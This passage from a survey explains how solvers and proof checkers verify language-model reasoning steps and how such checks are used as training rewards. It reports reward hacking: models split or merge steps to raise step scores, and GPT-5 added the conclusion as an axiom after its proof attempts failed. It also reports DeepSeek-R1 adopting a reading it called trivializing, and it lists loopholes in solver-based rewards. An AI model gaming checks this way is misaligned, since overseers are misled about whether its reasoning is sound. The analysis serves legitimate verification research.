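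Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. By their definitions, VeriCoT should report it as ungrounded. The premise about ages sets only an upper limit, which an age of 15 satisfies. A contradiction would need another premise, such as "a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023". Readers supply this fact so easily that its absence from the formulas is hard to notice.

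A step judged ungrounded may also be correct, because the model may just have failed to find the right premise, which was the most common failure in the experiments.

The table shows the results on three datasets, in percent. The last column follows from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
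| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On ProofWriter, passing VeriCoT's check was good evidence of a correct answer. On BioASQ, however, chains that failed reached the correct answer almost as often as chains that passed. These figures measure only whether answers were correct, so they provide little evidence of how well VeriCoT identifies bad steps.

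A version of VeriCoT that didn't search for premises, and also ran slightly different tests, had reasoning-chain pass rates of only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Most of what VeriCoT can check therefore depends on premises that a model adds afterwards.

Z3 would accept a false premise such as "the sky is purple", so VeriCoT can also ask a language model to review the premises. The model found support in the source for 87% to 96% of the premises that came from a text, and accepted 84% to 93% of the commonsense ones. It rated only 77% to 81% of the commonsense premises as necessary, so VeriCoT's list often makes a conclusion appear to depend on more premises than it does.

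Feng and colleagues also gave failure reports to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The verification pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

Two later systems require more detail about each step. *LogicTrack* (2026) divides a step into its context, an explanation and a conclusion. The explanation must include unstated knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and the solver tests each step while the model is still reasoning. *VeryTrace* (2026) records the facts and earlier steps that each step cites, and keeps a separate list of assumptions. However, its instructions let a step cite only facts and earlier steps, so the record doesn't show which lines depend on which assumptions.

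### Checking types instead of entailment

Another approach checks what kind of quantity each step produces. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) has GPT-5 write its solution as a series of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that name the values they use. Each value has a type, which includes a unit such as dollars or a count. A program tests whether each operation fits its inputs, accepting dollars plus dollars but not dollars plus a count of tickets. It also looks for a path through the operations from the numbers in the problem to the answer. The links between operations correspond to the cited lines in a Suppes–Lemmon table, not to its assumption sets.

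The idea comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches statements with types and proofs with programs. A proof of "if P then Q" corresponds to a program that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean works on this principle. Perrier's types are much simpler, so a well-typed solution can still be wrong. In the earlier ticket example, the club should subtract its £65 in fees from the £330 in sales, but adding them would also pass the unit check because both amounts are in pounds.

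The check can also reject correct arithmetic. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5 labeled the 60 as a count, so the program rejected 500 − 60 as a mismatch of units. Perrier describes this as invalid reasoning, but the problem says $60, so the error is in the translation rather than the subtraction.

Perrier tested two standards for certifying solutions. The relaxed one requires a path to the answer and suitable inputs for at least 30% of the operations. The strict one raises the 30% threshold to 80%, requires valid units in 80% of the operations, and adds a numerical consistency test. GPT-5 wrote three solutions to each of 199 problems from GSM8K. The system took a vote among the certified solutions and gave no answer if there were none.

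| Method | Questions answered | Correct, out of all 199 | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steps | not reported | 19.6% | not reported |
| Relaxed certification | 70.4% | 69.8% | 99% |
| Strict certification | 56.3% | 54.3% | 96% |

The third column counts an unanswered question as wrong, which is why strict certification appears to do worse. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that both standards were accurate when they gave an answer. Such a figure can be misleading if the certified questions are the easy ones, but that isn't the main reason for the lead over the baseline here, because the baseline correctly answered only 35 or 36 of the 140 questions that the relaxed system answered.

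The larger problem is the baseline, which prompted GPT-5 for answers without steps. Its score of 19.6% is very low for that model. In the Natural Program experiments, the much older GPT-3.5 scored 88% on GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought. The 50-point gain therefore doesn't show that certification improves on ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Perrier also reported that individual solutions were correct 87% of the time when they met the relaxed standard and 41% when they failed it. But this comparison covers 1,200 solutions, while three for each of 199 problems would be only about 600. Of the 1,200, 64% were correct, yet a vote among all solutions, certified or not, reportedly scored only 36%. These numbers are hard to reconcile, so they are weak evidence about how much certification contributed.

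Perrier reports that only about 40% to 60% of correct answers had completely typed solutions, and suggests that the rest involved unstated steps or leaps of common sense. Mislabeled units, like Joseph's $60, would also prevent a solution from being completely typed. Even a completely typed solution can contain invalid operations, because the strict standard allows some of them. The problems were also simple arithmetic.

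*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has models state two premises, a rule and a conclusion for each step. The problem is in English, but the model answers in a structured version of Non-Axiomatic Logic, which attaches a frequency and a confidence to every statement. A program computes what the rule permits and compares it with the model's conclusion. A step can pass this check even if its premises don't entail its conclusion, because some of the rules are for uncertain inference. One such rule goes from "robins are birds" and "robins fly" to "birds fly", with reduced confidence.

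This logic has something close to an assumption column. Every input statement has an identification number, and each conclusion lists the numbers of the input statements it was derived from, up to a limit. Li and colleagues call this list the evidential base. Two statements with overlapping lists can't be combined, to prevent a reasoner from counting the same evidence twice. A Suppes–Lemmon table allows lines with overlapping assumptions to be combined and merges their assumption sets.

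PCRLLM's results are weak. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 100 examples each and tested them on two-step problems. In many settings, fewer than a fifth of the answers were valid even under fairly loose grading. The program also can't trace a premise back to a sentence in the problem, so a model can invent a premise and then apply the rule to it correctly.

### Separating bad translations from bad reasoning

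When a solver rejects a step, the error may lie in the reasoning or in the translation. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine which by translating each step twice, once following the original wording and once after restating the step more strictly to expose unstated assumptions. If the two versions disagree substantially, or if a small rewrite consistent with the text removes the problem, SymDiag attributes the error to the translation. Otherwise, it tests the step for contradiction and entailment. If the step doesn't follow, the solver can supply a counterexample, as with the 40-year-old Charlie.

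Before this audit, 46.6% of attempts failed. Translation errors, which Cui and colleagues define as syntax errors in the generated program, accounted for 20.1 percentage points, and failures to run for another 5.5. After three rounds of feedback and correction, both had almost disappeared, and 81.4% of attempts passed. But a program with correct syntax can still misrepresent the sentence, and two translations can agree because the model misread the sentence the same way both times.

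SymDiag scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 at distinguishing sound from faulty reasoning on 240 human-reviewed solutions. It did better than the model judges and reward models in the comparison, but is still far less reliable than a proof checker.

### What the solver can't detect

A wrong formula can make an invalid step pass. Suppose the club refunds tickets (R) *only if* it cancels the match (Q). This means R → Q, which allows the club to cancel without giving refunds. If the translator writes Q → R instead, the solver will accept the step from "the club cancels the match" to "the club refunds the tickets", which is valid for the formulas but not for the original English.

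Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found a real example of a mistranslation. DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, then completed a proof in Lean and gave the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the translations and missed the error.

Pronouns and synonyms usually cause the opposite problem, in which a valid argument fails the check. If the translator uses one symbol for "the student" and another for "the pupil", the solver can't connect the two sentences. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reworded problems from six datasets without changing their logic, then had GPT-4 translate them for solvers to answer. Pronouns and indirect descriptions lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on average, synonyms by 22, changes in part of speech by 13, and changes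 in sentence structure by 11. Li and colleagues improved the results by having models keep a table that assigns all expressions for a concept to one symbol.

Using the same symbol across lines causes a different error when a word changes meaning between them. An example is the argument "The club refunds every ticket for a cancelled match. Ann got a ticket for parking outside the cancelled match. So the club refunds Ann's ticket." If the translator uses one symbol for both kinds of ticket, the conclusion follows from the formulas. The formulas show that the argument is invalid only if each kind has its own symbol. A table of concepts therefore helps only if it also distinguishes such meanings.

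A model can also add the premise it needs. Kim and colleagues had models translate 303 logic problems and then prove the translated conclusions without changing the translations. GPT-5 added an axiom anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. A program can catch such additions by comparing the original translation with the one used in the proof.

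That comparison doesn't detect a premise that was wrong from the start, which was DeepSeek-R1's more typical error. In one problem, the premise gave the place where someone had won, but the question was about the event. DeepSeek wrote that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. The proof succeeded, and there was no change between the two stages for the comparison to detect.

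When the models translated and proved in a single pass, they usually reported failure and seldom forced a proof. The reviewer judged that 95 of the 124 wrong answers in these tests came from accurate translations, though its mistake about Max suggests it may have missed others.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) limits what a model may enter as a premise. In the refund example, the model could enter "it rains" as a fact from the text, but not "the club refunds the tickets", because only a rule may produce that statement. This prevents the model from assuming the conclusion. The restriction doesn't show whether the text says that it rains, so a language model compares the facts with the source.

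Li and colleagues tested that second check on contract questions for which two separate translations had led to the same answer. With DeepSeek, the check withheld 63 of 252 wrong answers and 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Most of the wrong answers therefore remained despite agreeing translations, a valid derivation and a comparison with the source.

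### Connecting a checked proof to the original text

Even a correct formal proof may not follow the same steps as the written one. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links the two so that students can explore a written proof. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a Lean version meant to follow the original order, and GPT-5.1 matches its statements to the English ones. The tool then compares Lean's record of the known facts before and after each step to work out which earlier statements the step used. The resulting graph shows cited lines but not assumption sets.

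For one proof from the user study, the tool recovered 19 of the 22 links between statements (86%). This was a short undergraduate proof of the kind the tool was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about longer arguments. Two other proofs exposed weaknesses. In one, the text factored n² − 1 into (n + 1)(n − 1), but the Lean version substituted 2k + 1 for n, so the steps no longer matched and Lean approved a different argument from the one in the text. In the other, the final step had no incoming links because the Lean command that finished the proof introduced no new statement for the tool to trace.

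Sixteen students used both the tool and an ordinary written proof with a chatbot. Their answers to questions about the proofs averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. The tool didn't help them reorder scrambled proof steps.

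## Can models be trained to reason in cited, checkable steps?

Most of the systems described so far check a model's reasoning after the model has written it. A checker can also supply the signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, an attempt that reaches the right answer through an invalid step scores as high as a correct proof. Scoring the steps as well can separate the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a scorer may reward steps that merely look plausible, so that the model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A solver is an attractive scorer because how plausible a step sounds doesn't affect its result. The training systems below all record conclusions as formulas, and the first two also record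 cited lines, but none records assumption sets.

### PRoSFI: a reward for a fully verified chain

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used a method they call PRoSFI to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*). The model reasons in English and then rewrites the argument as a list of records. Each record has an identifier, a list of dependencies (the cited lines), a conclusion written as a formula, and a rule.

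In one example, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage (h3), that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h4), and that Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for her principles (h1). The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true. The trained model wrote two records, shown here with the formulas in English:

| Identifier | Dependencies | Conclusion | Rule |
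|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Hattie stands up for her principles | Universal instantiation + modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | h1, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain community respect | Modus ponens |

A solver or theorem prover tests whether the cited formulas entail each conclusion, but nothing tests the rule that the record lists. The first two records both pass, although the first lists two rules when the prompt specifies one, and the second needs a double negation as well as modus ponens. A record may cite at most four lines, and the last record must match an answer option.

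The reward has four levels:

| Reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The answer is correct and every step passes |
| 0.3 | The answer is correct but some step fails |
| 0.1 | The format is correct but the answer is wrong |
| 0 | The format is wrong, or the attempt fails in some other way |

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem eight times and compares each reward with the group's average. In a smaller group, for example, four attempts might earn 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.425. Training would make only the first more likely and would discourage the two that reached the right answer through a faulty step. Rewarding the answer alone would encourage all three attempts with correct answers. Early in training, when perhaps no attempt passes every check, correct answers still score above wrong ones, so the model can learn from the difference.

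The problems came from ProverQA, a synthetic collection of logic puzzles about people and their traits. ProverQA supplies a formula for every premise, and the prompt gives the model these formulas along with formulas for the answer options. The model only has to write new conclusions in the same vocabulary. The experiments therefore don't test how well the model translates premises into formulas, which is a separate source of error in systems such as VeriCoT.

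Chen and colleagues left out problems whose answer is "uncertain", trained the model on 769 others, and tested it on ProverQA's hard problems and on 128 harder ones they generated. The table shows percentages of attempts.

| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: judged sound | Harder: correct | Harder: judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Reward for Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
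| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard problems correctly, and 9% of its attempts were sound. Answer-only training thus doubled the number of correct answers, but most of the reasoning behind them was still faulty. In one such attempt, the model established that Alvaro faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. It then concluded that he overcame the challenge, which is natural to expect but was not supported by any premise.

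A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged soundness by reading the attempts. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts on answer-only attempts but found the ten on PRoSFI attempts slightly too strict, because two of those attempts had only minor faults (an unneeded premise in one step and a wrong rule name). Five of the ten PRoSFI attempts contained invalid deductions, which is more than expected from the 76% figure, though ten is a very small sample.

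An attempt can earn the full reward and still be unsound, because the solver checks only the records. It will miss a bad step in the English reasoning if the records leave that step out. It is also unclear whether the English or the records reflect how the model reached its answer. In the comparison, the answer-only model wrote ordinary prose and the PRoSFI model wrote records, so some of the improvement may come from the format rather than the reward.

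In the Lean row, the model had to write complete Lean proofs instead of records, with the same reward levels. It earned the full reward on only 13.8% of attempts at the hard problems and 4.4% at the harder ones. When a proof compiled, it was typically a single call to an automatic command such as "simp", with little connection to the English reasoning. Chen and colleagues write that this training lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with answer-only training, but their figures show this only for the harder set, while both were higher on the hard problems.

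The PRoSFI paper repeated its main comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who does which. Training used puzzles with three to seven characters. On puzzles with eight, answer-only training gave 94.3% correct answers and 47.9% sound attempts, while PRoSFI gave 97.4% and 80.9%.

### PROOF-R1: credit for the steps behind the answer

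PRoSFI gives the whole attempt a single reward, so a ten-step attempt gets the same 0.3 whether one step is bad or all ten are. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same records but scores each step separately. Its method, PROOF-R1, adds two restrictions based on the citations.

The first is that a conclusion can support later steps only once it has passed verification. In one problem, the premises include:

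- p1: Jayceon does not have raw talent.
- p2: If Jayceon is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both.
- p3: Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both.
- p5: Jayceon achieves success.

The untrained model cited p1 and p3 and concluded that Jayceon is not dedicated, which is the opposite of what they imply. It then used this conclusion to argue that he stays humble. The verifier rejected the first step, so the second one cited a line that was not available and failed too. After training, the model gave a correct proof. The assumption sets below are not part of PROOF-R1's output:

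| Assumption set | Line | Conclusion | Cited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p1, p3} | s1 | Jayceon is dedicated | p1, p3 |
| {p1, p2, p3, p5} | s2 | Jayceon does not stay humble | p2, s1, p5 |

Under the second restriction, only steps the answer depends on get credit for the answer. A program starts at the final line and follows the citations back to collect every premise and step behind that line. Zhang and colleagues call this collection the answer-supporting dependency closure. Here it contains both steps and the four premises above. It leaves out two other premises in the problem, one of which is about a different character. The premises in the closure match the assumption set of the last line, but only because nothing in the proof discharges an assumption.

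Each step also gets a verification score: 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if it is well formed but doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but fails one of two further tests, and 1.0 if it follows and passes both. The first test is whether the conclusion follows by the rule the model named, and the second is whether the step makes progress. Because some rules are harder to apply than others, training compares each score with a running average for steps that use the same rule.

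*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that the effect of training depends on which part of a response each score is applied to. Models wrote one argument that a statement is true, one that it is false, and one that the premises don't settle it, with Lean proofs for the first two. When each argument's score affected only that argument, Qwen3-8B averaged 93.7% correct answers on six benchmarks. When each score affected the whole response, it averaged 90.8%, below the 92.7% from rewarding only the answer and format.

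In the same experiments, training with rewards assigned at random raised the model's accuracy on these inputs from 90.0% to 91.9%. An improvement of a point or two in correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a reward taught the model to reason.

### Following, and following by the cited rule

PROOF-R1 applies two tests. A solver checks whether the cited lines entail the conclusion, and a program checks whether the named rule leads from those lines to that conclusion. With "modus tollens" written in place of "modus ponens", line 4 of the earlier faulty refund proof passes the first test but fails the second. PRoSFI applies only the first test.

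The table shows the percentage of steps that passed each test on ProverQA's hard problems after PROOF-R1 training.

| Model | Follows from the cited lines | Follows by the cited rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 90.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | 90.2 |

About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's valid steps don't follow by the rule it named. The gap between the two tests nearly closes for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, so it seems to reflect the weaker models' abilities more than the format itself. Qwen2.5-7B mostly learned to name its rules correctly. Across all difficulty levels, training raised its rate on the first test only from 67.6% to 70.2%, but more than doubled its rate on the second, from 18.9% to 41.2%.

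If the cited lines entail the conclusion, the premises still support it even when the rule name is wrong, and a reader who only wants to know that can ignore the name. A checker for a Suppes–Lemmon table needs the correct rule to compute the assumption set. Part of the gap may also arise because the second test accepts only citations of lines that have passed it, so one wrong name early in a proof can make later steps fail.

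It is also unclear how strict the second test is. Zhang and colleagues say it requires the cited lines to entail the rule's premises. Taken literally, this would let any valid step pass as modus ponens. If the cited lines entail C, they also entail "if A then C" for any A. When A is one of the cited lines, they therefore entail both premises that modus ponens needs to give C. The results show that the program must be stricter than this definition.

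The evidence from the first test is stronger. Zhang and colleagues rechecked Qwen2.5-7B's proofs with two other solvers and with Isabelle, a proof assistant, and got identical rates on both tests.

They also removed each part of the method in turn. The figures are percentages for the hard problems.

| Model | Version | Correct answers | Steps that follow | Steps that follow by the cited rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
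| Qwen2.5-7B | Full PROOF-R1 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No step verification | 37.9 | 40.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No dependency closure | 41.4 | 44.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full PROOF-R1 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No step verification | 90.3 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | No dependency closure | 89.6 | 93.6 | 85.7 |

All of these versions produce the same kind of record, so this comparison avoids the problem with PRoSFI's comparison. The reward for valid steps improves the steps themselves as well as the format. The closure made a large difference to the weaker model and a small difference to the stronger one.

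PROOF-R1's lead over PRoSFI is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues compared it with a much weaker PRoSFI than the original. Both papers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, but the model answered 93% of the hard problems correctly with PRoSFI in Chen and colleagues' tests and only 45% with PROOF-R1 in Zhang and colleagues'. PRoSFI's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues reimplemented it. Neither their version nor any other competing method, including answer-only training, scored above about 40%. They trained only a small set of added weights, used smaller batches, and offered "uncertain" as a third answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers.

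Two methods that need no training gave slightly more correct answers than PROOF-R1 with Qwen3-8B, but one of them, Graph of Verification, generated more than seven times as much text. PROOF-R1's training also carried over to problems written by people. On 51 such problems from the FOLIO collection, Qwen3-8B applied the cited rule correctly in 59.7% of its steps after training, compared with 38.9% before.

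### How a model can game a reward for steps

Models have raised their step rewards in many ways without reasoning better, mostly in recorded cases where another model assigns the reward. In *ScalePRM* (2025), when part of the reward was the average score per step, models split simple operations into needless sub-steps, which raised the share of correct steps. Under another formula that divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training runs in which models ended up writing one enormous step or none at all, and its remedy was to add a reward for the correct answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same one over and over.

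Using a solver as the scorer closes some of these loopholes but leaves others. The simplest is to skip intermediate steps, since the entailment test accepts any valid inference, however large. PRoSFI therefore allows only four citations per record, much as ProofGrid allowed five. The limit doesn't prevent this in short problems. Hattie's answer depends on three premises, so a single record citing all three would earn the full reward without showing any intermediate step.

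A model could also try to earn reward with trivial steps, because a restated premise always follows from itself. PROOF-R1's progress test rejects a conclusion that repeats an earlier one, restates a cited line, or is a logical truth, and such a step scores at most 0.3. Training subtracts a running average from the score, and that average can't go below 0.3, so a trivial step never earns positive credit for verification. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for software agents, which might rerun the same test command to convince a judge that they are fixing a bug. Its symbolic checks score each action −1 or 0, so they can penalize padding but never reward it.

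Circular steps fail in PROOF-R1 for the same reason as in a proof table: a step can cite only premises and earlier conclusions.

The training reward only partly discourages irrelevant steps. A valid deduction about the wrong character gets no credit for the answer, but it still earns its verification score, which counts three times as much. A model could also bring a useless step into the closure by citing it where it isn't needed, since an extra citation never makes an entailment fail. A solver could detect some of these surplus citations by finding a smaller set of lines that still entails the conclusion. There is no sign that the models exploited this. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 355 tokens after PROOF-R1 training, almost the same as before, while answer-only training more than doubled their length.

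Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, make progress part of the reward itself. Their method, SPRING, has the model translate a puzzle's clues into formulas and then alternate English reasoning with formal steps. The steps cite nothing, and a solver tests each one against all the clues. A valid step is novel if it meets three conditions:

- It doesn't follow from the puzzle's general rules alone, such as "one person per house".
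- It doesn't follow from those rules together with the earlier steps.
- It isn't equivalent to a clue.

One of their examples is a puzzle with three houses. Bob lives in the house where someone drinks tea, the tea drinker lives in house 2, and Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat's owner. The table shows how the definition applies to some possible steps.

| Step | Novel? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
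| Bob lives in house 2 | Yes | It combines two clues |
| Alice does not live in house 3 | Yes | It uses the clue about the cat |
| Alice lives in house 1 | No | It follows from the first two steps and the general rules |
| Bob owns the cat | Yes | It uses the clue about the cat again |
| Bob lives in house 2 | No | It repeats the first step |

The definition rightly gives no credit for the repetition, but it also gives none for placing Alice in house 1, a real inference that Ali and colleagues include in their own solution. A step that only combines earlier steps never counts as novel, even if it helps the reader. SPRING doesn't penalize such steps, but it gives the model no incentive to write them.

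The full reward also covers the answer. Let a be the accuracy of the answer, n the novelty score, s the score for whether the steps are consistent with the answer, and c the score for contradictions. The reward is

0.60a + 0.15 (if the output can be parsed) + 0.10 (if the format is right) + (0.5 + 0.5a)(0.40n + 0.30s − 0.15c).

The last term applies only if the translated clues can all be true together. It counts for half as much when the answer is wrong, so novel steps increase the reward most when they lead to a correct solution.

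The table shows the percentage of logic-grid puzzles each model solved completely. The first column of results is for the better of two versions trained without rewards for steps.

| Model | No step reward | SPRING without the novelty reward | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

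For three of the four models, a step reward without the novelty reward gave worse results than no step reward. Removing the penalty for contradictions as well brought Qwen3-4B back up to 66.1%. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty alone discourages bad steps without guiding the model toward useful ones. Without the novelty reward, the model's failed attempts were also longer, averaging 49 steps per unsolved puzzle compared with 9 for the full system.

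### No rule discharges a supposition

Neither PRoSFI nor PROOF-R1 lets a model suppose something and later discharge it. PRoSFI has no fixed list of rules, so a model could write "conditional proof" in the rule field. But every record has to follow from the lines it cites, and a supposition such as "suppose it rains" doesn't follow from other lines.

PROOF-R1's list of rules for training contains modus ponens, modus tollens, and-introduction, and-elimination, two rules for "either A or B but not both", universal elimination, and disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A", conclude B). A last entry matches the final line to an answer option. For FOLIO, Zhang and colleagues added seven families of rules about "all" and "there is". All of these rules merge the assumption sets of the cited lines without removing any assumptions. A program could therefore compute every assumption set from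 the citations alone, as it can for a Hilbert proof.

The price is that some ordinary arguments have no step-by-step proof under the training rules:

- **Conditional proof.** The solver accepts the refund argument as a single step from the club's two policies to the conclusion, but no training rule justifies it. The FOLIO list includes a version for statements about everything, as a ready-made rule.
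- **Proof by cases.** Given "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R", the rules can't reach R unless another premise settles which of P and Q is true.
- **Reductio.** "If it rains, the club cancels" and "if it rains, the club does not cancel" together imply that it doesn't rain. Modus tollens can't show this without first knowing whether the club cancels.

Writing the supposition into each line as an "if" doesn't solve the problem, because some of the resulting lines fail the progress test. In the refund proof, the first two derived lines would become a logical truth and a restated premise, and PROOF-R1 would reject both as trivial.

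These limits matter little for ProverQA, whose reference proofs use only the training rules. They matter more for Knights and Knaves, where the natural method is to suppose that someone is a knight and look for a contradiction. Ali and colleagues solve one example by supposing that A is a knight, inferring that B is a knave, and eventually reaching a contradiction. They conclude that A is a knave and B is a knight. They call the inference about B valid under the supposition, but SPRING's solver tests each step against the clues without the supposition, so it would mark "B is a knave" as a contradiction and penalize it. To avoid the penalty, the model would have to write "if A is a knight, then B is a knave".

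VeriLogic avoids this difficulty because its models write proofs in Lean, which handles the discharge of assumptions. In one example, the premises state that Elian either lacks refinement or has good taste, and the proof considers each case in turn. But the verification score depends on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, so a proof with an error in its last line gets the same score as one with an error in its first.

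## What becomes of temporary assumptions in free-form reasoning?

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 give models no way to make suppositions. A model that reasons freely makes them and mixes them with guesses, mistakes and ideas it abandons halfway. An assumption column for an unedited chain of thought, or trace, would have to show which of these statements each later line still depends on.

Take a small invented puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cal each work one shift at the club, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, one person a day. Bob works the day after Ann. Cal does not work on Monday. A model might reason as follows (the letters are for reference):

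> (a) Cal probably works on Wednesday. (b) That leaves Monday and Tuesday for Ann and Bob. (c) Bob works the day after Ann, so Ann works on Tuesday. (d) Wait, no, Ann works on Monday. (e) Let me double-check. What if Bob works on Monday? (f) Actually, it's easier to start with Ann. (g) Suppose Ann works on Tuesday. (h) Then Bob works on Wednesday and Cal works on Monday. (i) But Cal doesn't work on Monday, so Ann doesn't work on Tuesday. (j) So Ann works on Monday, Bob on Tuesday and Cal on Wednesday.

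The answer is correct. On the way to it, the model does four different things that look much alike in prose:

| Act | Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | (a) | Treats "Cal works on Wednesday" as true without proving it |
| Retraction | (c), (d) | Asserts that Ann works on Tuesday, then takes it back |
| Abandonment | (e), (f) | Raises the possibility that Bob works on Monday, then drops it without a result |
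| Supposition | (g) to (i) | Supposes that Ann works on Tuesday, reaches a contradiction and concludes the opposite |

Only the supposition is discharged. The abandoned idea begins the same way, but the model draws no conclusion from it. Bob can't work on Monday, because Ann would then have to work on Sunday, but the model stops before working this out.

Sentences (c) and (g) contain the same false statement, that Ann works on Tuesday, but only (c) is an error. In (c), the model presents the statement as a consequence of the clues and its guess, but it doesn't follow from them. In (g), the statement is only a supposition. "Cal works on Monday" in (h) is also false and contradicts a clue, but it follows from the supposition and the other two clues. A proof by contradiction needs such false lines, because true statements never contradict each other. A grader that compared each sentence with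 the solution would mark (c), (g) and (h) wrong. It needs the assumption set to distinguish the error in (c) from the legitimate steps in (g) and (h).

### The same reasoning as a table

| Assumption set | Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | Ann, Bob and Cal each work one of the three days, one person a day | Premise |
| {2} | 2 | Bob works the day after Ann | Premise |
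| {3} | 3 | Cal does not work on Monday | Premise |
| {4} | 4 | Ann works on Tuesday | Supposition |
| {2, 4} | 5 | Bob works on Wednesday | 2, 4 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 6 | Cal works on Monday | 1, 4, 5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 7 | Ann does not work on Tuesday | 3, 4, 6, reductio |
| {1, 2} | 8 | Ann does not work on Wednesday | 1, 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 9 | Ann works on Monday | 1, 7, 8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 | Bob works on Tuesday | 2, 9 |
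| {1, 2, 3} | 11 | Cal works on Wednesday | 1, 9, 10 |

The proof table omits six of the model's ten sentences. It adds line 8 because the model went from "not Tuesday" to "Monday" without ruling out Wednesday. The order of the days is still an unstated premise, and a solver would need it written as a formula.

A table has no rule for retracting a line, so whoever converts the trace has to delete the retracted claim and every line that cites it.

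If the model had stopped at (d), the guess would have remained as a fourth assumption, one the problem doesn't supply. The answer for Ann would have been right, but that line would have depended on the guess and clues 1 and 2, without using clue 3. A checker would reject that as a solution. Line 11 proves the guessed statement from the three clues, so the statement now depends on them instead of on itself.

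"Bob works on Monday" could have stayed too, as a supposition that no other line cites. It would cause a problem only if the model later wrote "we've already ruled out Monday for Bob", because no line in the table supports that claim. A checker for NDL, the proof language that Arkoudas and Batzoglou used, would reject a step citing the claim because it would be missing from the assumption base.

The result is a proof of the answer, and no longer a record of how the model found it.

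### How often do models make assumptions?

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning traces into steps of a sentence or less, then labeled the steps and the links between them. One of their eight step labels is "Assumption", for a premise that the model marks as not necessarily true and that later steps depend on. They based this label partly on natural deduction. However, none of their 14 link labels marks the discharge of an assumption, so the annotations show where an assumption starts but not always where it ends.

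Four of the researchers first annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. The traces came from an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Agreement was high, at 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 more traces containing about 247,700 steps. These came from five models answering the same 252 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate topics such as whether to ban flag burning.

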